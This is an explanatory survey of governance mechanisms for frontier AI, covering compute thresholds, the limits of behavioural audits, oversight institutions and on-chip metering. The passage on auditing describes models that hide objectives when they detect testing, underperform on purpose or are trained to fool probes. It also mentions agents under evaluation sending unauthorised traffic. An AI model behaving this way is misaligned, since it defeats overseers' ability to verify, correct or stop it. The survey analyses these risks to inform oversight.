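# Control and transparency mechanisms for powerful AI and whether they can work in practice

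## What control and transparency mean for powerful AI, and who could provide them

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then carry out many kinds of task, from writing software to answering graduate-level science questions. A small number of companies build the most capable ones, called frontier models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The risks it reviews include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that people can no longer direct. These risks have prompted many proposals for governing frontier models, most of which aim either to let outsiders find out what developers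 are building or to give somebody the power to limit or stop it.

A control mechanism is any rule, power or device by which a person or institution can limit, delay, withdraw or stop an AI system or its development. A transparency mechanism is an arrangement that gives the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator information about a system or its developer. (Engineers also use "AI control" for a research programme on getting safe work out of models they do not trust. That is a different subject.)

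Control and transparency are each of little use without the other. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a study of how recent laws treat AI that companies use in-house, gives an example of control without transparency. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, officials could demand a developer's code, data and model, but they would already have to know which companies to investigate. The European Union has had the opposite problem. Developers of general-purpose models came under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) noted in its guidelines that it could take no enforcement action for another year. During that year, an official who read something alarming in a developer's notification could try to persuade the developer to act but could not compel it to.

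### One model from training to use

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting a very long list of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so much of what follows depends on who has a copy.

Training a new frontier model is hard to hide because the main stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which set out much of the case for governing AI through its hardware, describes data centres as large as several football fields, which cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a large power supply. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks such sites through satellite images and permit records.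 In November 2026 it estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

An outside observer can estimate the size of a data centre but cannot tell which model, if any, is being trained there. Whoever runs the machines has the records that would show this. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, already log chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to keep such records. The developer also knows about a training run before anyone else does. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that companies notify regulators when they commit the chips, typically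 three to four weeks before training starts.

Several parties could stop the run at this point. The developer can halt it, a cloud provider can cut off access, and a government can forbid it where the law allows. A chip maker can refuse to sell, but it has little control after the sale unless the chip has a built-in mechanism for governing its use. The advantage of stopping now is that no copy of the model has spread, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and Erben and colleagues concede that a regulator can learn little about risk from an early notice.

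When training ends, the first users are usually the developer's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the world's most advanced systems will always appear first inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper explain that this stage matters because companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may let them write to internal code or launch further training runs. Internal use produces none of the user complaints, press coverage or rivals' tests that follow a public release, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, could see more, but only if the company agrees or a law requires it. The power to stop a system at this stage rests almost wholly with the developer. California's SB 53, a disclosure law of 2025, covers internal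 use, but the federal bill had no way to enforce anything against a system used only inside the company. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, the government has inspectors on site and live access to monitoring data.

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack. Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks usually take the form of if-then commitments. For example, if the model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add stronger security and monitoring before going further. When the company releases the model, it also publishes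 a system card, which reports test results and gives some account of the model's training and limitations.

These documents give outsiders most of what they know about a new model, but the tests behind them have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave differently in ordinary use. The developer also usually writes the framework, runs or commissions the tests, and edits the card.

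### Open and closed release

A developer can permanently lose control of a model by releasing it. It can keep the model entirely private, offer it through a chat application, or let other programs send it requests over a paid connection, known as an API. In all these cases the weights stay on machines the developer owns or rents, and the model is "closed". The developer can filter requests, suspend accounts, fix faults for everyone at once, or switch the model off. A government can also order the developer to switch a model off, as the United States did in June 2026 when it had Anthropic withdraw two models.

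An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody may download. Some developers also release the training data and code, but the weights are enough to run the model. Publishing the weights lets researchers examine the model directly, small firms and poorer countries adapt it to their own languages and needs, and hospitals run it without sending patient records to another company. But nobody can recall the model once it is published. Websites that host it can delete their copies, which hinders casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can repost it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

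The best open-weight models were estimated at that date to be about a year behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays near that size, a regulator who restricts a closed model over a dangerous ability gains roughly a year before a model with the same ability can be downloaded. That may be enough time to prepare defences, but the restriction only delays public access to the ability unless it also covers open releases.

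### After release

When a closed model is in public use, the company serving it can see every request, and the cloud provider hosting it could in principle keep a record of traffic. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines whether an earlier proposal for cloud providers to act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers during training also works for models in use. The proposal carries over in part. Of twenty mechanisms he examined for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already operate. He rated none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

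Use is also harder to monitor in practice than training. A customer renting chips for a training run is large and easy to identify, while use consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Monitoring those requests means seeing what people ask, which raises a more serious privacy problem than counting chip-hours does. And when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, there is no provider to monitor the requests.

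### Who can see, and who can stop

Eight kinds of actor could help provide control and transparency. The international bodies in the last row of the table are still mostly proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes bodies modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and the non-proliferation treaty, but such plans were at best in early negotiation when Ansari surveyed them in April 2026.

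| Actor | What it could see | What it could limit or stop | Where its power runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whatever they choose to measure, at every stage | Training, internal use, release, and service of a closed model | Downloaded or stolen weights; pressure from competitors |
| Chip makers | Who buys chips, and how many | New sales; later use only if chips contain governing devices | Chips already sold or resold |
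| Cloud providers | Customers' identity, chip-hours, power and network traffic | Access to rented chips, for training or for running a model | Developers' own data centres; customers who split work among providers |
| Outside evaluators | What the developer or the law lets them examine | Nothing directly; they can warn, and sometimes publish | The developer's consent |
| National governments | What the law lets them demand, and what is visible from outside | Chip exports, and training or release within their reach | Foreign developers; missing legal powers |
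| State governments, such as California's | Safety policies, incident reports, summaries of internal use | Mainly breaches of their own disclosure rules | No independent check on what developers report |
| European Union | Notifications, documents, its own evaluations | Sale in the EU, through recall; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Copies already downloaded; use outside the EU |
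| States acting together | What shared monitoring or inspectors could find | Chip supply and large training runs in all member states | States that stay out |

Cloud providers look like the strongest candidates for an independent check, because the industry is so concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But Google and Meta train large models of their own, so they would be keeping the records on their own training runs. Ansari found that the EU, American and British arrangements he compared all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

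### Counting computation

Lawmakers need a way to decide which models deserve this attention, preferably before the models exist. Most base this decision on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which legal duties apply. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

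The European Commission gives a formula for the total, C:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieve. This example assumes a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the 989 × 10^12 at which the Commission rates NVIDIA's H100. It also assumes 40% utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so 100,000 chips would need 694 hours, or about 29 days. The same cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under three days. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken this cluster nearly five months.

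A second estimate can be calculated from the model's design. For many language models, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with a trillion weights therefore reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false report. Both figures are still imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when it had actually used more than 10^25.

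Capability has no such unit. A test score depends on which questions the tester picked, how the tester ran the model, and how much computation the model may spend on each answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that when extra computation brings no improvement, the cause may be a real limit of the model or the design of the test. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that officials can count and owners can withhold. A developer can also estimate computation from its plans, but it can test a model only after making it.

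However, training computation is a seriously flawed proxy for capability or danger. Better methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold lets through steadily stronger models. Retraining a finished model for a particular skill can greatly improve that skill with little extra computation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the Commission's guidelines leave the large model's training computation out of the small one's total. None of the threshold rules Ansari reviewed counts computation at the time of use, yet he suggests that an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times.

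Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, raising a threshold tenfold offsets only about 17 months of growth. The argument for a threshold of 10^26 is that only a few companies can manage training runs that large, once or twice a year. But Epoch AI has projected that between 10 and 80 notable models will exceed it by 2027.

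Erben and colleagues sensibly recommend using the threshold as a filter to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, then examining those properly. EU law allows this, because the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

### Four senses of "feasible"

Disputes over whether any of this can work often mix up separate questions, and the compute threshold illustrates each of them.

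Technical feasibility means whether a device or test works, and against what kind of opponent. Engineering assessments and experiments can provide evidence of this. For example, a cloud provider's logs could probably expose a false report by one of its customers, but this check might not work against a state that runs its own data centres.

A mechanism is legally feasible if someone has the authority to act, and the evidence for this is in statutes, orders and enforcement records. Legal authority can lag behind the technology. For example, Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act entitles regulators to see the same cloud logs.

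Institutional feasibility is whether a body has the staff, access and time to use its authority. Studies of what developers publish and reports from evaluators who have worked inside the companies help to assess this. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 largely because the lower figure would cover more models than officials could examine carefully.

Political feasibility concerns whether governments and companies will adopt a mechanism and then keep it. Surveys, theoretical work on incentives, and comparisons with arms-control treaties are all relevant to this question. Ansari judged that the American reporting rule had shown such reporting to be administratively workable. But a new administration revoked the order in January 2025, about fifteen months after its predecessor issued it.

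## Theoretical arguments about what overseers can know and enforce

Whether a rule can work depends partly on whether anyone can tell if a developer has complied. For some rules on frontier models, this is doubtful even with a cooperative developer and a well-funded regulator, because compliance depends on a fact about the model that current tests may not be able to establish.

### Proving that something is absent

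*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) inventories laws, guidelines and codes, including seventeen that at least thirteen jurisdictions adopted or strengthened after 2019. On the paper's reading, these increasingly presume evidence that something is absent: that a model has no hidden objective, shows no early signs of escaping human control, and has only limited power to cause a catastrophe.

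The evidence is usually behavioural. Testers give the model prompts or tasks and score what it does. If a model conceals an objective whenever it recognises a test, its test record will match that of a model without that objective. An official who has only the record cannot tell which of the two models the developer has built, and more results of the same kind will not help.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the point as a theorem with three conditions: testers observe only a finite set of situations, models can respond to cues that accompany testing, and two possible models act identically in every tested situation but differently in some other. Under these conditions, no test of behaviour alone can tell those two models apart. In Santos-Grueiro's illustration, testers run agents through 1,000 grid layouts where blue guardrails always flank a bridge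 over lava. An agent that avoids lava everywhere passes every test, but so does one that avoids it when guardrails are visible and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

The proof is short because its third condition already assumes most of the conclusion. The proof shows that a deceptive model could pass, but doesn't estimate how likely a developer is to produce one. The second condition is realistic, however, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

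Seth and Sankarapu call the resulting mismatch the audit gap. They rank access on a five-step scale:

- the model's behaviour only
- documents about the model as well
- partial access to its internal activity (grey-box)
- full access to weights, training data and the training process (white-box)
- access by state bodies with statutory powers

The audit gap is the distance on this scale between the access a rule assumes and the access independent verifiers can routinely get. Green means no gap, amber means special access arrangements could close it, and red means verifiers do not yet have the necessary access at scale. Seth and Sankarapu also define fragile assurance as a safety claim that may be true, but for which an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it.

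They code California's SB 53 red. Under that law, the developer reports on its own assessment of catastrophic risk, and outsiders cannot verify the underlying claims from tests and documents. They code Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, amber. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire, is the only entry they code partly green. It mostly covers what tests can measure, such as demographic bias and robustness to specified inputs. The rest is amber because the toolkit does not measure hidden objectives or deception.

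These codings depend on a disputable reading of the law. SB 53 requires a report, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that the report means little unless the developer can establish that certain dangers are absent. Their matrix lists the same kinds of evidence for California and Article 55 but gives them different colours, so the colours seem to depend more on the claim they read into each law than on its place on the access scale. They checked only four of their 21 entries against the original legal texts. They also concede that legislators may have chosen to regulate process, such as documented risk management, because certainty is unattainable. On that view, SB 53 requires only what developers can supply, though the problem returns if anyone treats a filed report as evidence that the model is safe.

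### What clean test results can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should reassure a regulator. Let r be the rate at which a risky model produces harmful answers, and s the lower rate of an acceptable one. After n independent prompts with no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the risky one change by this factor:

[(1 − r) / (1 − s)]^n

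A regulator might start at even odds that a model is risky and run 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If r is 1% and s is 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.07 and leaves about a 7% chance that the model is risky. If r is 0.1% and s is 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77 and leaves a 44% chance. If s is still half of r, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds once r falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Safety benchmarks are therefore adequate for common harms but fall short by orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones, and Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

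Widening the gap between how often a test elicits harm from unsafe models and from safe ones improves the test more efficiently than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's made-up examples, a skilled attack succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failure of that attack then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at r = 0.1%. But if an unsafe model conceals itself perfectly, the case Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes, the attack succeeds equally often against both, so the factor is exactly one and no number of attempts provides any evidence.

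Concealing a test from a model is usually a matter of degree. Santos-Grueiro also shows that the probability of any action can differ between tests and ordinary use by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the model's surroundings reveal about whether it is being tested. If tests and ordinary use were equally likely, surroundings that made the model certain which it was in would give an I of 0.69. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most ten percentage points, so testers have good reason to make tests resemble ordinary use. But a difference of ten percentage points is large if the action is catastrophic, and reducing the limit to 0.1 percentage points would require an I of 0.0000005.

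Tests are much better at showing that a danger is present than that it is absent. If testers repeatedly get a model to give working instructions for a weapon, they have shown that it can. A law that lets a regulator block a model when tests find a danger therefore needs less from testing than a law that requires someone to certify the model as safe.

### Looking inside the model

White-box methods, which study a model's internal activity, might expose a hidden objective that never appears in its answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect signs of something such as deception in that activity. In activation patching, researchers replace part of the activity with activity from another input to see which components cause a behaviour. Some evidence suggests that deeper access helps. *AuditBench* (2026) cites an exercise in which three of four teams found a planted objective,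 and another in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

Seth and Sankarapu do not think these methods can close the gap yet. Models store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They propose a voluntary pilot in which verifiers check whether the results agree across a probe, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum passing scores in advance, and verifiers would publish failures as well as successes. They consider parts of this feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but secure computing environments cannot yet handle the full procedure on models above about 405 billion. If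 the pilot fails, they recommend that governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

Overseers could also do without proof about the model. Researchers in AI control, as engineers use the term, design safeguards meant to limit harm whether or not the model has hidden aims. Overseers then need evidence that the safeguards hold in actual use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise accepts that no verification regime gives absolute guarantees, and grades audits by the confidence they justify. At a lower grade, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the highest, they would detect a serious violation before it caused significant harm.

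### Systems that outgrow their overseers

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, asks whether oversight weakens as systems become more capable than the people who assess them. He rates six existing arrangements on six requirements from political theory:

- Legitimacy: the arrangement justifies its decisions in terms that the people bound by them could accept.
- Accountability: an independent forum can obtain information, demand explanations and impose consequences.
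- Corrigibility: outsiders can correct, constrain or halt the system.
- Non-domination: the people affected can effectively contest decisions.
- Subsidiarity: authority sits at the lowest level that can use it effectively.
- Institutional resilience: the arrangement can survive the failure of one part.

The systems in the table become more capable relative to their overseers from left to right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the medical devices in the second case. Rost includes the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) only as a comparison.

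| Requirement | Sentencing software in US courts | AI medical devices (FDA) | EU AI Act | Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | UK AI Security Institute | Frontier developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
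| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Legitimacy and non-domination are the most consistently strained. Rost argues that this is because people must understand a decision before they can accept or contest it, whereas a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. Corrigibility therefore depends more on legal powers than on understanding. For example, the FDA can recall a device, but the UK institute cannot compel a developer to do anything.

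Why overseers lack knowledge also changes along the scale. COMPAS, a sentencing tool, is simple enough for a trained statistician to assess, and only trade secrecy prevents this, so compulsory disclosure would solve the problem. Disclosure helps only partly when a regulator has more than 1,250 devices to watch, or when technical committees turn a law's principles into detailed standards. Rost thinks disclosure fails when a model's abilities cannot be counted the way nuclear inspectors count centrifuges, when a model detects that it is being tested, and when a company writes, runs and interprets its own checks.

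Rost is the only rater, and he acknowledges that his sample cannot separate the effects of more capable systems and weaker institutions. The last two columns suggest that institutions matter a great deal, since both concern frontier models but their ratings differ on every requirement. A legislature could also end self-policing by creating an outside overseer, but no law could remove a model's ability to recognise tests, so compulsory evaluation would still leave the problem of proving absence.

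### Why disclosure can fail

Even accurate information may achieve little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that make developers describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her personal data needs to be able to query the training set. AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of that data, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that gives people the right to query it.

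Legal duties to disclose often go unchecked in practice. American nutrition labels are a poor model for AI disclosures, though advocates often compare the two. Random samples in 1994 showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the two responsible agencies stopped random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AI disclosure law, AB 2013, names no enforcing agency, and a developer that discloses honestly may face a copyright suit that costs more than the penalty for disclosing nothing.

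The impact gap remains even when the information is sufficient and correct. Consumers may not understand it, or may have no better product to choose. Companies may also comply in unhelpful ways. After a rule required companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty than under-reporting.

The same three tests apply to safety disclosures. A duty to publish evaluation results should specify which decision the results should inform, who can check them, and who can act on them. The impact gap may be narrower here, because the main readers are regulators and specialists who can interpret the results for others, a role Shen and colleagues want policy to support. The enforcement gap is probably wider, because a claim that a model has no hidden objective is subject to the audit gap, whereas a laboratory can measure the vitamins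 in a tin of food.

### Several authorities or one

Disclosure also needs someone who can act on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while this can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use that capacity. By this definition, an evaluator who can only warn or publish does not have control, and neither does someone who understands a problem too late. For example, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under evaluation in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

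Rosenbacke and colleagues favour a polycentric arrangement, in which several partly independent centres each use their own powers and watch one another. They favour it because no organisation controls the whole chain from chips to everyday use, and the chain crosses borders. Even without a treaty, developers can publish the names of those who can stop a system, legislatures can attach conditions to military budgets, investors can vote against companies that give no answers, and hospitals and banks can refuse to buy from those companies.

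*From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that several jurisdictions can try out different rules, and that spreading out veto power makes the system harder to capture. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that overlapping authorities also provide a backup if one fails. The UK institute illustrates the danger of having no backup. Its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, and Rost finds that nothing would replace it if it failed.

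The argument for a single authority is that when several agencies share responsibility, none may be accountable. American food labelling is divided between two main agencies with different definitions, while a third polices advertising. Shen and colleagues conclude that a disclosure law should name one primary agency and give it adequate resources and proportionate penalties. Rost's comparison of scattered sentencing oversight with the integrated FDA also supports a single authority on accountability and corrigibility, but it supports scattered oversight on resilience, because staff cuts of about 15% strain the FDA, while no single failure could bring down sentencing oversight nationally.

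Advocates of one final authority still have to decide who should hold it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts two candidates to decide what AI systems may do inside organisations. One is the frontier developer, which sees new dangers first, and the other is the organisation using the system, which authorises its actions and bears the consequences. Neither is a public body, and each has a commercial interest in the result.

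Whether a developer can avoid the authorities matters more than how many there are. If a release needs approval from several bodies, each one adds a safeguard, but if the developer can choose among them, the most permissive sets the standard. Developers can mostly avoid pressure from investors and customers, since a company that one fund rejects can approach another. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that contracts bind only those who sign them, that a developer could move its work elsewhere, and that lasting oversight will need legislation. *The Digital Gorilla* sensibly suggests coordinating on existential risks and basic rights, and letting societies experiment with the rest. For a step that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, this favours giving one body a clear duty to decide and others enough access to challenge it.

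### Openness, security and trade secrets

Each of these bodies needs information that developers have reasons to withhold. While AB 2013 was before the legislature, opponents raised concerns about trade secrets, and amendments reduced "a description" of training data to "a high-level summary". xAI, which develops the Grok models, still sued to block the law. It argued that the law violated the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First by compelling speech. It also argued that competitors would benefit more than consumers. That objection is somewhat persuasive against a vague summary, from which the public learns little, but it does not apply to confidential disclosure to a regulator.

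Security is a more serious reason for secrecy. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the same probing that confirms how a model refuses dangerous requests could help an attacker disable the refusals. Publishing who can stop a system also reveals whom to pressure. Publishing a test can spoil it, because its results mean little once the questions have entered a model's training data.

Giving different audiences different access eases these conflicts. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make public that a record of each major decision exists, who was responsible, whether anyone challenged the decision, and what happened. A supervisor would see the evidence, and each omission from the public version would need a stated reason and time limit. In the pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose, verifiers would repeat the developer's checks inside a sealed computing environment without taking away the weights.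 *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a high assurance level at which an oversight body receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. It also anticipates government involvement, partly because some of the information concerns national security.

These arrangements protect secrets, but the public must trust a supervisor whose evidence it cannot see. Giving access to a second, separately funded verifier would make the public less dependent on that supervisor.

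### Who checks the controller

A supervisor can fail because it depends on the company it supervises. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books while Enron paid it millions of dollars. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask who pays the supervisor and who can dismiss it. They would pay supervisors from a pooled fund, appoint them for fixed terms, and require a waiting period before they could work for a company they had overseen. Even with independent funding, supervisors would still need the company's cooperation and expertise to understand what they see.

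An independent supervisor may also fail to act. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors record their decisions not to intervene, so that others can review them. They would also keep emergency orders short and allow a fast appeal, to guard against needless stops.

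They concede that every checker would need another to check it. They propose a small foundation that would publicly judge whether developers had adequately explained who holds the power to stop a system. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its money, and it would dissolve if no developer or fund took part within two years. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Because the foundation would not inspect models, it could expose a company that had no effective supervisor, but not a supervisor who had misjudged a model.

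## Engineering assessments and export records for controls on AI chips

Overseers cannot yet measure much of what they want to know about a model, but they can detect a large cluster of chips and count the operations it performs. A seller can also refuse to supply chips, while a published algorithm remains available. Regulators are also drawn to chips because very few companies can make advanced ones. As of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced processors, and Samsung and Intel were the only other makers. The factories that make these processors need machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A government with influence over these suppliers could in principle require them to build governance features into every new AI chip.

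### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Policy papers often discuss on-chip meters and kill switches without asking whether engineers can build them. Ansari reviewed the engineering literature in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rated 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce limits. His scale has four points:

- Currently deployable: production systems or working prototypes exist.
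- Near-term: the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.
- Requires R&D: the idea is technically plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- Speculative: only a concept exists.

Several mechanisms appear twice in the table because a simple version is ready and a more robust one is not.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; software that recognises AI training by cooperative customers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of customs data | On-site inspection | Cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
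| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; a chip registry; recognition of training that customers try to disguise | Remote checks using security features already on commercial chips | Limits on cluster size imposed outside the chip; controls on all advanced chip production |
| Requires R&D | On-chip metering; location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Proof of what a cluster ran; proof of how a developer trained a model; records from a sealed monitoring processor; remote checks that withstand a hostile state | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip itself enforces |
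| Speculative | None | Training that starts only when several parties sign | Networking limits built into chips; political agreement to remote disablement |

Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work, not on the judgment of a panel of engineers. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. He accepts that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

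### Billing records, identity checks and electricity

The easiest place to start is with the billing records that cloud providers already keep. In one proposal, a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a compute threshold. The provider does not need to read the customer's code or data to do this.

A customer can defeat this by splitting the work. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In theory, its developers could have presented the training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each and divided them among several providers, so that each provider saw only part of it.

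Identity checks would make splitting harder. They resemble the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. A provider verifies who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it, and what it wants the chips for. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American cloud providers to verify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models. It also required reports on clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

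A single provider can run such checks easily, but a customer it turns away can go to another provider or another country. Banks face the same problem with criminals who split payments to stay below reporting limits. Governments responded by forming the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards and review one another's compliance. Ansari thinks a similar body could coordinate oversight of computing power without a treaty. However, the comparison doesn't extend to companies with their own data centres, because they need no intermediary.

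Electricity use could reveal some of those private sites. Utilities already meter large facilities, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre. But power readings alone cannot be used to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would lead to false alarms. They also work only at large scale, whereas BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

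### Three designs for an on-chip meter

On-chip metering would count operations inside the chip, so a regulator would not have to rely on figures from a cloud provider or developer. Ansari compares three designs, and none has a working prototype fit for regulatory use.

The first design, by an engineer named Petrie, places thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some logic that the chip needs, and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number and the licensing authority returns a licence signed with a secret key. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits at manufacture. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the block disrupts the logic it controls, which makes the chip useless.

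Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. The share of the chip that 10,000 blocks would take up is therefore at most:

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that protecting against voltage tampering and eavesdropping on power use takes extra circuitry. But even blocks four times as large would use only 2% of the chip's transistors. The greater weakness is that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no sealed boundary around them. Having many blocks partly compensates, since an attacker has to defeat many of them.

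The second design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts one "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. All instructions and data pass through this processor, which can count operations without double-counting and produce signed records of what the chip did. If someone breaks the seal, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Engineers can concentrate their defences on one enclosure, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. Nobody has established how much routing all traffic through a second processor would slow the chip.

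The third design uses counters that H100s already contain, which track operations, memory access, power and traffic between chips. An added circuit could limit these to a maximum set by a licence. This design is the cheapest because most of the hardware already exists. It is also the easiest to cheat, because engineers built the counters to find faults and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them.

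Ansari would use existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and sealed processors for agreements between rival states. This division is sensible because a state can prosecute a company for manipulating its counters but can't prosecute a rival government for doing the same.

### Checking where a chip is

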